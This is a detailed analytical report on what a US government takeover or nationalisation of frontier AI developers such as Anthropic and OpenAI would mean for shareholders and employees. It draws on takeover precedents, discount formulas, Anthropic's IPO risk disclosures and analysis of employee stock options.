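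**Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.** The government put the two mortgage companies into conservatorship in September 2008, under a law Congress had passed weeks earlier. Shareholders kept their stock, but the Treasury received rights to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing, and a 10% dividend on the money it put in. In 2012, as the companies returned to profit, officials replaced the dividend with a claim on nearly all their profits. The Treasury supplied about $191 billion and had received about $300 billion by the time the payments stopped.

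Shareholders argued that this second step had taken the value of their stock. In Collins v. Yellen in 2021, the Supreme Court held that the regulator had acted within its powers as conservator. It also ruled that the president must be free to dismiss the regulator's director, but this did not get shareholders their money back. A federal appeals court rejected the takings claims in 2022, reasoning that companies under a conservator had lost the right to keep the government out. In 2023 a jury in Washington found that the 2012 change had broken an implied duty of fair dealing and awarded shareholders about $612 million, well under half of what they had asked for. Interest raised the total to roughly $800 million. Both companies were still in conservatorship in 2025, when the Trump administration was discussing a sale of shares.

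Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the best evidence that owners can lose a great deal even after a company recovers. The government took control of the two companies when they were weak, then kept their profits after they recovered, and the courts mostly allowed it.

### Britain and France

European courts give governments more room to pay less than full value. In 1977 Britain nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding companies and based the compensation on what their shares would have been worth between September 1973 and February 1974. That period ended on the day of the election that brought the Labour Party to power. Labour wanted to nationalise the companies, so using these dates kept the threat of seizure from lowering the price much. But British prices then rose by roughly 80% before the takeover, so owners who received the early-1974 value in 1977 could buy only a little over half as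 much with it as they could have in early 1974.

Several owners complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which accepted Britain's compensation scheme in Lithgow v. United Kingdom in 1986. The court said that a government pursuing economic reform or social justice could pay less than full market value, and that judges should respect its choice unless it was clearly unreasonable. Britain still had to pay an amount reasonably related to the companies' value. The American standard is stricter, at least on paper, because a worthy purpose does not reduce what the government owes.

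French judges were more demanding. After François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981, his government set out to nationalise five big industrial groups, 39 banks and two finance companies. In January 1982 the Constitutional Council ruled that the state could take them but that the compensation was inadequate. For listed companies, the formula combined average share prices from 1978 to 1980 with assets and past profits. The Council objected that the formula allowed too little for inflation, ignored the value of subsidiaries and deprived owners of their 1981 dividends. Parliament then used the highest monthly average share price between October 1980 and March 1981, before Mitterrand's election, and added 14%. The government paid in bonds that holders could sell, which the Council accepted.

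The owners of Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, got nothing. The bank had run short of cash in 2007 and survived on more than £20 billion of public loans until Britain nationalised it in February 2008. Parliament told the valuer to assume that the government had withdrawn its support and that the bank could not carry on. On those assumptions, the valuer valued the shares, which had last traded at 90 pence, at zero. Shareholders objected that the bank's assets exceeded its debts and that a central bank should lend to banks that are merely short of cash. English courts rejected their challenge, and the European Court of Human Rights dismissed it in 2012, because the state had no duty to lend and shareholders had no right to the value that public lending created.

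### A profitable developer and a failing one

The table sets out what old owners received in each case.

| Takeover | Condition of the company | What old owners received |
|---|---|---|
| American railways, 1917 | Operating | Yearly payments based on past earnings, and the railways back in 1920 |
| Penn Central, 1976 | Bankrupt, with saleable assets | About $2.1 billion, after creditors had taken most of the company |
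| British aircraft and shipbuilding, 1977 | Mixed | Compensation based on 1973–74 values |
| French groups and banks, 1982 | Mixed, many healthy | Bonds worth slightly more than pre-election share prices |
| Northern Rock, 2008 | Dependent on public loans | Nothing |
| AIG, 2008 | Close to bankruptcy | About a fifth of the company, later less |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Failing, later profitable | Shares that still trade, and a jury award of about $612 million |
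| General Motors, 2009 | Bankrupt | Nothing for shareholders, part of the new company for bondholders |

In most of these cases, the main question was what the owners would have had if the government had not stepped in. The French industrial groups would have kept trading, so their owners had a lot to lose. Northern Rock would have closed, so its owners had little to lose. Penn Central's owners were in between, because the railroad was bankrupt but other buyers would have wanted parts of it.

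Anthropic looks like the French groups because, with over $200 billion raised or in hand and a daily share price, it could easily show what a takeover had cost its owners. The government would owe the full market value and would have to argue for years to reduce it even slightly. A court might let it pay in bonds, since Justia notes that the old rule requiring payment in money has weakened, but the bonds would have to be worth as much as the cash.

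Suppose OpenAI's investors stopped covering its losses and it ran out of money while owing $100 billion. If Microsoft would have paid $150 billion for its models, brand and staff, shareholders could argue that a government takeover cost them the $50 billion left after debts, or about 4% of November's $1.25 trillion valuation. If the best offer were $60 billion, the creditors would take everything, and a court would probably award shareholders nothing. The owners of a failing AI company would therefore do best if another company made a serious bid before the government stepped in. Officials could save the government money by discouraging bidders, for example by warning that a merger would break competition law, but the owners could sue over that.

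The government may be able to take a healthy company for less money if it changes the law well before using it. Congress could let a regulator put an AI developer into conservatorship whenever it saw a serious threat to national security. The courts gave Fannie's and Freddie's shareholders little protection partly because Congress had already given their regulator similar power, and Monsanto could not claim compensation for the use of data it submitted after the rules had changed. People who bought shares in Anthropic after such a law passed would find it hard to argue that they had expected the government to leave the company alone. Existing owners could object that the law itself had lowered the value of their shares, but courts rarely order the government to compensate people for a power it has not yet used.

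## How the risk of takeover changes what a company is worth

The threat of a takeover can cost owners money even if the takeover never happens, because investors pay less for shares that a government might later take. The loss depends on how likely a takeover is, how much the owners would recover, and whether it would come when the company was failing or thriving. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, a 2% chance of takeover each year lowers a company's value by a fifth. The prices of AI developers show no discount that anyone can confidently attribute to this risk, but they move so much for other reasons that a discount of a fifth could go unnoticed.

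### The basic formula

A company is worth the money its owners can expect to receive from it, reduced because they have to wait. Investors calculate the reduction with a discount rate *r*, the yearly return they could earn elsewhere at similar risk. If the company will pay out *CF* (cash flow) next year, and the payout then grows at a rate *g* every year, its value is *CF*/(*r* − *g*). A company that pays $4 billion next year, with *r* at 10% and *g* at 6%, is worth $4 billion / 0.04, or $100 billion.

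Now suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that the government takes the company and the owners recover a fraction *c* of its value. They lose the rest, 1 − *c*, with probability *h*, so on average the risk costs them *h*(1 − *c*) of the company's value every year. This has the same effect as slower growth. Subtracting it from *g* gives:

*Value* = *CF* / (*r* − *g* + *h*(1 − *c*))

If *h*, the yearly chance of takeover, is 2% and owners would recover half, the average yearly loss is 1%. The denominator rises from 4% to 5%, and the company's value falls from $100 billion to $80 billion. If owners would recover nothing, the denominator rises to 6% and the value falls by a third, to about $67 billion. With yearly payments, the last term should also be multiplied by 1 + *g*, which makes each fall about one percentage point larger. A 2% yearly chance adds up to 18% over ten years and 45%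 over thirty, and the formula assumes that the risk never goes away.

The formula also assumes that owners recover a fraction of a price that fear of a takeover has already lowered. American courts are meant to ignore that drop when they set compensation. If owners instead recovered half of what the company would have been worth without the threat, its value would fall by 17% rather than 20%. If they recovered all of it, the threat would not lower the company's value, however likely the takeover was.

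### Why growing companies lose more

The same risk of takeover lowers a company's value more if the company is growing quickly. The table keeps the discount rate at 10%, the yearly chance of takeover at 2% and next year's payout at $4 billion.

| Yearly growth | Value without the risk | Fall if owners recover half | Fall if owners recover nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 billion | 9% | 17% |
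| 3% | $57 billion | 13% | 22% |
| 6% | $100 billion | 20% | 33% |
| 8% | $200 billion | 33% | 50% |

A company whose payouts never grow pays out about 61% of its present value in the first ten years, so its owners would already have most of their money if the government took it over in year eleven. If payouts grow 8% a year, owners receive only 17% of the value in that time, which leaves many more years in which a takeover could happen before they have been paid.

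Frontier developers are even more exposed because they don't pay their owners anything yet. Suppose the company growing at 6% paid out nothing for its first ten years. If owners recovered half its value after a seizure, each year of waiting would take another 1% off what the company is worth today, and the total fall would be about 28%. No company grows at 8% forever, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a given chance of seizure would clearly take a smaller share of a mature electricity company's value than of OpenAI's.

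### How high the yearly chance might be

Nobody can observe *h* directly, and the available estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. According to a Reuters column by Mike Dolan, Nicholas Mulder of Cornell University counts half a trillion dollars of assets that governments have taken worldwide since 2020, the first such surge since the 1970s. The world's stock markets are worth well over $100 trillion, so governments have taken the equivalent of less than 0.1% of that value a year. Anderson-Samways and Delaney surveyed professional forecasters and policy experts, who put a 4% chance on a nationalised company leading an American project to build very advanced AI by 2035, or roughly 0.4% a year. Traders on Kalshi put a 40% chance on the government taking operational control of some AI company or project before 2030, or about 14% a year.

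| Basis for the yearly chance | Yearly chance | Fall if owners recover half | Fall if owners recover nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide seizures since 2020 | 0.1% | 1% | 2% |
| Survey of forecasters and experts | 0.4% | 5% | 9% |
| The example above | 2% | 20% | 33% |
| Kalshi price in June 2026 | 14% | 63% | 77% |

Investors in AI companies don't believe the last row, and they have good reason not to, because the Kalshi question is worded broadly and few people had bet on it. The survey figure seems the best of the three for a frontier developer, although it depends on very advanced AI arriving by 2035 and doesn't concern any particular company. At Anthropic's record price in December, a 5% discount would be about $80 billion.

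### Why timing matters more than the overall chance

The formula assumes that a takeover is equally likely in good years and bad, which is probably wrong for an AI developer. If its models came to do the work of millions of people, the company would be enormously valuable, and far more voters and officials would want the government to take it over.

Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of being worth $1 trillion and a 10% chance of being worth $20 trillion. Its expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20, or $2.9 trillion. Now suppose the government would consider a takeover only if the company reached $20 trillion. There would then be a 50% chance that it took the company and paid the owners a quarter of its value, or $5 trillion. If the company succeeds, the owners can therefore expect the average of $20 trillion and $5 trillion, or $12.5 trillion. The company's expected value falls by 26%, to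 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12.5, or $2.15 trillion, although the overall chance of a takeover is only 5%.

The next table moves the same 5% chance, with the same payment of a quarter, to other circumstances.

| When the government would take the company | Expected value | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $2.90 trillion | None |
| Equally often whether it succeeds or disappoints | $2.79 trillion | 4% |
| Only if it disappoints | $2.86 trillion | 1% |
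| Only if it succeeds | $2.15 trillion | 26% |

A rescue like the one Schneier and Sanders propose belongs in the third row, because shareholders have little left to lose after a crash. Even if the government paid them nothing, the chance of such a rescue would reduce the company's value beforehand by less than 2%. Investors therefore have much more reason to worry about Sanders's plan, or about an emergency caused by a very powerful model, than about nationalisation after a crash. The history of oil also fits the fourth row, since governments mostly seized oil companies when prices were high.

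American courts would normally award the owners of a healthy company much more than a quarter of its value, and owners who received full market value would lose nothing. The example is more realistic for measures that avoid compensation. If, instead of seizing the company, Congress taxed away half the shares in half of the cases where the company succeeds, the expected value would fall by 17%, to $2.4 trillion.

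Some people buy AI shares as insurance, expecting the shares to make up for their losses if AI destroys their career. A government takeover after mass job losses would take away that protection just when they needed it. The shares are therefore worth less to them than an estimate based on average returns, unless the government would use the profits to support people who had lost work.

### Taking control without buying the company

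A government is more likely to take over a company if doing so is cheap, and Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that Anthropic may be unusually cheap to control. If a company has 100 million shares worth $2 each, the government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and still choose the directors. At Anthropic, the government would need only the special shares held by the founders and the trust, which carry no claim on profits. Porcaro thinks a court would award something for these shares because control has value, but possibly far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic then hoped to list.

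Ordinary shareholders might have trouble claiming that they had lost anything, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its stated mission ahead of profit, and because it warned investors that the trust might act against their interests. But Porcaro expects shareholders to sue and engineers to leave, and thinks judges might be sceptical of such a novel seizure.

Taking control cheaply can hurt shareholders more than a full purchase would. If the government had to buy every share at the market price, *c* would be 1 and shareholders would lose nothing from the risk. Suppose instead that it took only the two special shares, paid shareholders nothing, and appointed directors who ran the company in a way that cut the value of the ordinary shares by 30%. Suppose also that the low cost raised the yearly chance of a takeover to 5%. The average yearly loss would be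 5% × 0.3, or 1.5%, and the company's value in the basic example would fall by 27%.

The founders kept control partly so that investors could not push them off their mission. But this also means a hostile government could gain control by taking fewer shares. The problem is less severe at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes and owns about 13% of the stock, so a government that took his shares would have to pay for about an eighth of the company.

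### How state backing can make a company worth more

A government that owns part of a company may protect it, and investors will pay for that protection. In the formula, backing that lowered the return investors demand from 10% to 9% would exactly cancel the effect of a 2% yearly chance of a takeover that paid them half of what their shares were worth. Backing could lower that return, or raise profits directly, in three ways.

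Lenders charge less interest if they expect the state to back a debt. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt, which it repays after its other debts, trades at around 8.5%. If state backing lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by two percentage points, the company would save $2 billion a year.

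A government is less likely to blacklist a supplier it partly owns. Anthropic earns less than 1% of its revenue from government agencies, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so it would gain less from more government work than from an end to official hostility. SpaceX, which launches rockets for the government, depends far more on government contracts.

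If investors expect the government to save a company, they worry less about the worst outcomes. In the $2.9 trillion example, government backing that raised the company's value in the disappointing case from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion would add $450 billion to its expected value, more than half of what the takeover risk removed. But rescues have usually protected lenders much better than shareholders, as at General Motors and Northern Rock, so an expected rescue would mainly make borrowing cheaper.

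Dolan also mentions the opposite worry, that a state stake drives away private investors and brings politics into how the company is run.

### Intel and other companies with a state shareholder

Intel is the favorite example of supporters of state stakes. The government paid $20.47 a share in August 2025, about 17% below that day's closing price of $24.80, so the terms took some value from the other shareholders. The shares still rose about 5% on the day of the announcement. By June 2026 Intel's value had quintupled, and the government's roughly $10 billion investment was worth about $50 billion, according to Reuters.

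The stake can hardly explain most of that. For a company growing at 6% to become five times more valuable through cheaper capital alone, the return its investors demanded would have to fall from 10% to 6.8%. That would be a huge effect for a passive 10% shareholder to have. Nvidia's purchase of $5 billion of Intel shares in September 2025, which raised the price by more than 20% in a day, probably did more, along with general demand for chips. But Nvidia might have been less interested in Intel if Washington had not just promised to support it, so the two causes are not entirely separate.

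Smaller companies rose much more sharply on the news. Shares in MP Materials rose by about half on the day it announced its deal with the Pentagon in July 2025. Lithium Americas nearly doubled that September, after reports that the administration wanted a stake, and Trilogy Metals more than tripled in October. These jumps are better evidence than Intel's long rise, because they came within hours of the news and are hard to attribute to anything else. But all three are mining companies that needed money and permits, and the government was bringing both.

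A frontier developer would gain less from the same news, because it would be giving shares away in the hope of gentler treatment, not selling them for money it needed. Giving away a 5% stake in new shares would benefit the existing owners if it lowered the chance of a shutdown or seizure enough to raise the value of the whole company by more than about 5.3%.

### What Anthropic told investors about politics

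A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish a prospectus describing what could go wrong. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results. It has 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's prospectus has 38 pages of risks out of more than 250.

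The political warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are direct, although none names Donald Trump. The company says its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. It expects this might include investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff. It also warns that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted", as quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Despite these risks, Anthropic tells investors that it has supported political groups and expects to continue.

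The prospectus also describes past government actions, including the Pentagon's blacklisting and the threat to use the Defense Production Act, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). It covers the export control on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department later lifted, and warns that officials could do something similar again. It also mentions the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry and possible antitrust objections to Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

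SpaceX gave investors a narrower warning than Anthropic did. According to Mint's comparison of the two documents, SpaceX described the risk of losing government business, as contractors routinely do. Anthropic warned that officials' opinion of it could also affect its commercial customers and partners. That warning is reasonable, because the Pentagon's designation worried many of Anthropic's business customers in 2026.

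Anthropic is less clear about nationalisation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists "possible nationalization" among the political risks in the prospectus. Porcaro, who had the amended version when writing two weeks later, thought it might omit the risk that the government would seize control cheaply. Both could be right if Anthropic mentioned nationalisation in general but did not explain how little a government might have to take. In the amended version, Anthropic does disclose that the founders and the trust together can elect the whole board, and Porcaro's argument rests on this fact.

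Anthropic's warnings about public opposition focus on accidents and data centres. It says a serious safety incident involving any company's model could cause "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses", and that controversy over data centres could bring new charges and requirements. Before the filing was published, CNBC reported that it would list the public's dislike of AI as a "key risk factor", according to Gizmodo. In their letter to investors, the founders say they expect economic disruption like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude". They promise $200 million for work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

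Anthropic also lists taxes aimed at AI companies as a risk. These could cost shareholders more than a small chance of takeover would. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, so it kept 11 cents of each dollar of revenue before certain costs. Amodei's suggested token tax of 3% of revenue would take more than a quarter of that if the company could not raise its prices. If margins eventually reached 40%, the same tax would take less than a tenth of the margin.

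OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing, so it has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's.

Long lists of risks are weak evidence of what a company expects. Investors can sue over a serious danger that a prospectus left out, so lawyers have good reason to include unlikely ones. Anthropic gives no probabilities for any of the risks it lists. Jay Ritter of the University of Florida, who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The lists are more useful for showing which dangers buyers can't later say they didn't know about.

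### Whether share prices show a discount

After the export control in June, Roytburg asked whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion fully reflected the government's power to switch off Anthropic's main product. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, expected the two sides to make up and then quarrel again six weeks later. Temporary interruptions to sales lower a company's cash flow without changing who owns it. If officials took a product off the market for two weeks every year and the company never made up the missed sales, it would lose about 4% of that product's revenue. It would lose a larger share of its profit, because it would still have to pay for the computers.

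One way to look for a discount is to compare Anthropic, which defied the government, with OpenAI, which has cooperated more. The table shows each company's value divided by four times its third-quarter revenue. For Anthropic, it uses the fully diluted values.

| Company and date | Value | Revenue at a yearly rate | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November funding round | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion | 31 |
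| Anthropic, offer price in November | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| Anthropic, record price on 3 December | $2.2 trillion | $68 billion | 32 |

At the offer price, Anthropic looks 29% cheaper than OpenAI, about the discount a serious takeover risk might produce. Two weeks later it looks slightly more expensive, and the chance of a takeover did not change enough in that time to explain the shift. The two companies also differ in growth and profit, and OpenAI's price comes from a small private sale, so the comparison cannot show at either date whether takeover risk affects Anthropic's price.

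Investors did not seem to fear a government takeover when Anthropic went public in November. The share price valued the company well below the $2 trillion that people had discussed in early October, according to The Tech Portal. In between, Anthropic published its political warnings and the Democrats won Congress, but Anthropic also reported slower growth, and OpenAI found investors more cautious than it had hoped. Demand was then stronger than Anthropic had expected. A week after the election, it set a range of $70 to $78 a share, and it sold at $83. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed just over $97 on their first day, even though American stock indexes reached seven-month lows.

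Before the prospectus came out, the research firm PitchBook (2026) expected the share price to include a discount for Anthropic's dependence on a few suppliers, unless the company showed a credible plan for the years after 2029. Some investors may also pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, or because ordinary shareholders have no control over it. All three would lower the share price, as takeover risk would, so the price alone is not enough to tell how much of any discount is due to takeover risk.

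Economists usually get round this by comparing how a company's share price moves in the hours after a piece of news with how similar shares move. That works badly here because neither Anthropic nor SpaceX had a public share price when the Pentagon's dispute began, and OpenAI still has none. Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, but most of their value lies outside the business a government would want. Proposals also have little chance of success when they are announced. If investors gave Sanders's bill a 1% chance of becoming law, its publication should have moved a company's shares by about half a percent.

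Ordinary news moves these companies much more than that. thezvi noted that prediction markets on Anthropic's value fell about 4% on its third-quarter revenue, roughly the whole discount implied by the survey of forecasters and experts. The share price fell 36% from its highest point to its lowest in its first week on the Nasdaq. Analysts also disagreed about its value. Morningstar estimated $92 a share, while Melius Research set a two-year target of $155.

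A better test would compare two investments in the same company that a takeover would affect differently. If the government bought out a healthy Anthropic, its bondholders would probably be safer while its shareholders might lose money, so news that made a takeover more likely should lower the shares and raise the bonds, whereas bad news about the business would lower both. Options that pay only if the share price multiplies would react even more strongly to takeover news, because the most damaging takeovers are those that follow great success. Anthropic's shares have traded for barely two weeks, so there has been little news to test this on.

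## What a takeover would do to employees' shares

Staff at the leading developers could lose a larger fraction of their holdings in a takeover than outside investors would, because much of their pay is promises about shares. Long-serving Anthropic employees, however, would lose about the same fraction as any other shareholder. Recent recruits at any developer could lose nearly all of their holdings, and the government might not owe them any compensation.

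### How developers pay staff in shares

A young company can recruit people it could not otherwise afford by offering them equity. A stock option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share's value on the day of the grant, so it pays off only if the share price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share later, so it keeps some value even if the price falls. Both usually vest over several years of service.

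Anthropic's early staff got stock options on very good terms. Options granted up to 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and those from 2024 had an exercise price of $1.30, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. On 30 September 2026 option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, including $73 billion on vested options, and the average exercise price was $2.91. Anthropic also owes staff restricted stock units, for which it still had $23.7 billion of accounting cost to record at the end of June, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

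Nobody outside the company knows how evenly staff share this wealth. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated before the listing that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Both figures come from models. The company has also offered stock to staff who are not researchers. A 2024 advertisement for an administrative job included stock on top of a salary of $140,000 to $190,000.

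The rules for selling shares after Anthropic's listing give a rough idea of how much its staff hold. Staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* puts at up to 316 million shares. If that is right, they held about 3.2 billion shares and options in total, roughly a sixth of the company. These would be worth about $400 billion at the 4 December price of $126, which *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports. Current employees hold less than this, because the group includes former staff, outside directors and perhaps some other shareholders. OpenAI has not had to publish comparable figures.

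### When staff can sell

Employees of a private company usually cannot sell shares without its help, so OpenAI and Anthropic have occasionally arranged sales in which investors or the company buy shares from employees. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026), The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* and IBTimes UK.

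| Sale | Amount | Price | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | Company valued at $61.5 billion | At least two years' service, up to 20% of a person's shares and $2 million each |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | Company valued at $500 billion | Shares held for at least two years, up to $30 million each |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66 billion | $25.91 a share | Open to selected shareholders, including current and former staff |
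| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | Company valued at $852 billion | OpenAI bought the shares with its own money |

More than 600 people sold shares in OpenAI's October 2025 sale, and about 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), staff of the two companies had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, before OpenAI's August purchase.

Anthropic's staff can sell their shares more easily since the company listed, but they still can't sell quickly. They can sell another 35% of their holdings after the annual results early next year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set up a plan only in a five-day window around each quarter's results, and many must then wait 60 days before the first sale. Someone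 who decided to sell just after a window closed would wait about five months. Google and Meta listed their shares years ago, so their staff can usually sell soon after their stock units vest.

Truman seized the steel mills within hours of signing an order, and the AIG rescue took about a day to arrange. Anthropic's staff could not react that fast. A bill to take over AI companies would take months to pass, which would leave them time to sell their shares, though probably at a price that already reflected the bill.

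### A share, an option and an unvested unit

Suppose a share is worth $100 and an option lets its holder buy one at $60. Exercising the option today would bring a gain of $40. If the government pays $50 a share, the shareholder loses half the share's value. The option becomes worthless, because nobody would pay $60 to receive $50.

An option holder's loss depends mostly on the exercise price. The table compares the $60 option with one at $3, close to the average at Anthropic.

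| Government pays per share | Shareholder's loss | Loss on an option at $60 | Loss on an option at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | None | None | None |
| $80 | 20% | 50% | 21% |
| $60 | 40% | 100% | 41% |
| $50 | 50% | 100% | 52% |

Anthropic's early employees are therefore in almost the same position as shareholders. People who received options when the price was already high have much more to lose. The table also understates the damage to the $60 option, which has extra value before a takeover because the share might rise further before the option expires. A compulsory purchase removes that extra value, even at a fair price for the share.

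An employee with 100 shares, 100 of the $60 options and 100 unvested units has $24,000 on paper. If the government pays $50 a share and honours the units at the same price, the employee gets $10,000, a loss of 58%. If it cancels the units, the employee gets $5,000, a loss of 79%.

Courts might well allow the government to cancel unvested units without payment. The employee has not yet done the work that would earn them, and American employers can usually dismiss people before their units vest. A 1923 Supreme Court ruling also favours the government. In 1918 officials had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for the year, and a company called Omnia lost a contract to buy some of that steel cheaply. The Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel, and the loss of the contract was only a consequence. A government that bought Anthropic's shares could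 argue that it had likewise taken no property from holders of unvested units. The holders would have a better argument if the law itself cancelled their units.

Companies that buy a rival often replace its employees' unvested units with their own, because they want the staff to stay. A government that wanted to keep the staff would have the same reason to be generous, even if the courts did not require it.

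### The five steps of state control

Staff would feel most of the milder measures only through the share price, although a modest fall can wipe out recent options.

| Step | Shares already owned | Options | Unvested units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | Lose value if compliance costs cut profits | Move with the shares, and recent ones swing more | Vest as planned |
| Orders and restrictions | Fall if sales fall, usually without compensation | Recent ones may become worthless | Vest as planned, perhaps at a lower value |
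| Public stake of 5% in free new shares | Lose about 5% | Old ones lose about 5%, recent ones more | Lose about 5% |
| Conservatorship or rescue | Survive, but may lose most of their value | Mostly become worthless | May vest into nearly worthless shares, or officials may end the scheme |
| Full ownership | Bring close to market price if the company is healthy, perhaps nothing if it is failing | Bring the payment less the exercise price | Depend on the law and on whether the government wants the staff |

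Sanders's 50% levy would halve the value of existing shares. Because it would also apply to shares issued later, private owners would hold half the company but bear the whole cost of each grant to staff. They would probably want smaller grants or none.

### Northern Rock, Fannie Mae and AIG

Northern Rock provides the clearest record of what staff lost. More than 85% of the British bank's employees belonged to its share schemes, according to Corporate Adviser's *Northern Rock employees face loss of jobs and share savings* (2008). In spring 2007, when a share cost over £11, the shares staff had received over the previous decade were worth £80 million. The price had fallen to 90 pence by the time Britain nationalised the bank in February 2008, so those shares were worth about £6.5 million. The official valuer then valued them at zero.

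Staff who had saved but not yet bought shares did better. Under the savings scheme, an employee put aside money every month for several years and could then buy shares at a price fixed at the start or take the savings back in cash. Employees who were still saving expected to recover their money. Most of those who had finished saving had kept the shares they bought, and they lost those shares.

The law also cancelled rights to receive shares in the future. The valuer considered these rights separately and found that they too were worth nothing, according to Accountancy Age's *No compensation for Rock shareholders* (2010). British law had therefore recognised that a promised share might deserve compensation. The Upper Tribunal upheld the valuation. Current and former employees were among the roughly 150,000 private shareholders who backed an unsuccessful court challenge, according to The Independent.

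Many employees also faced losing their jobs, while the government needed others to stay. The National Audit Office (2012) found that when officials planned how to split the bank in two, they had to consider how to keep and motivate the managers recruited after nationalisation.

Fannie Mae employees kept their shares when the government put the company into conservatorship in September 2008, but the shares lost most of their value. The price closed at $7.04 on the Friday before the announcement and at 73 cents the following Monday, and it did not return to $7 until about 2025. Fannie Mae could no longer issue shares without the Treasury's consent, so it had to use cash to retain employees. In 2009 the regulator defended plans by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to pay about $210 million in retention bonuses to some 7,600 employees.

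AIG's bonuses caused a much bigger row. In March 2009, six months after its rescue, the insurer paid about $165 million to staff of the unit whose bets had nearly destroyed it, because it had promised the money before the rescue. The House of Representatives voted within days to tax such bonuses at 90%, though the Senate never passed the bill. A government that took over an unpopular company and tried to keep its staff could face a similar backlash over their pay.

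### Whether staff would stay

The threat of a takeover could drive away a developer's staff before any takeover happened. Suppose a grant of units vests in four equal parts, one each year, and a takeover would cancel whatever had not vested. With a 2% chance of takeover each year, the first part has a 2% chance of being cancelled and the last nearly 8%, so the whole grant loses about 5% of its expected value. A company could make up for that with a slightly larger grant. If a bill to nationalise the company had a 50% chance of passing within the year, most of the grant would lose about half its value, and employees would have good reason to leave before the vote.

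Employees could find work elsewhere. Meta has tried to recruit researchers from OpenAI and other developers with nine-figure pay, according to reporter.gr's *OpenAI*. But moving to an American rival would not protect them from a law that covered the whole industry. The risk of such a law makes cash in advance more attractive than shares, and foreign employers more attractive than American ones.

In Convergence Analysis's 2024 brain-drain scenario, China and Saudi Arabia recruit successfully because they pay in advance, while American developers pay mostly in shares that staff cannot easily sell. Anthropic's listing has since made its shares far easier to sell. A takeover would put American employers at a disadvantage again, because the government could not offer shares. The group lists compulsory work for the US government as a possible measure in extreme cases. That could stop people from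 leaving, but researchers forced to work may not do their best work.

Schneier and Sanders accept that many employees would leave rather than work for civil-service pay, and they admit that employees would give up "hypothetical billions in equity". If the takeover followed a crash, the shares would already be worth little, so employees would mainly lose future pay. The main federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, close to the top of the salary range Anthropic advertised for an administrator. But Schneier and Sanders also want the research to resemble a national laboratory's, and most of America's national laboratories are run by contractors who set pay outside that scale. A public developer could do the same without offering Silicon Valley's share packages.

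A government that took over a thriving company would face a much larger bill. At the end of September, Anthropic's unvested options alone had $46 billion in paper gains, about 280 times the AIG payments that outraged Congress. Politicians elected by voters angry about lost jobs would find it very hard to spend that much on keeping AI engineers. They could try to keep only a few hundred key people, but the other employees would probably resent it.

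### Whether staff would resist

Employees have shown that they can overturn a decision about who runs their company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The dismissal also put at risk a planned share sale at a valuation of $86 billion, so money was probably one of their motives. A government-appointed board could face the same threat if another employer were willing to hire the staff.

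Employees do not always side with their company in politics, as Greg Brockman's donations showed at OpenAI. Some who fear the technology might welcome a takeover by a government that promised to slow it down. According to thezvi, Class E votes at Anthropic are almost entirely proportional to the stock that employees have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes are often those who have promised to give a lot away.

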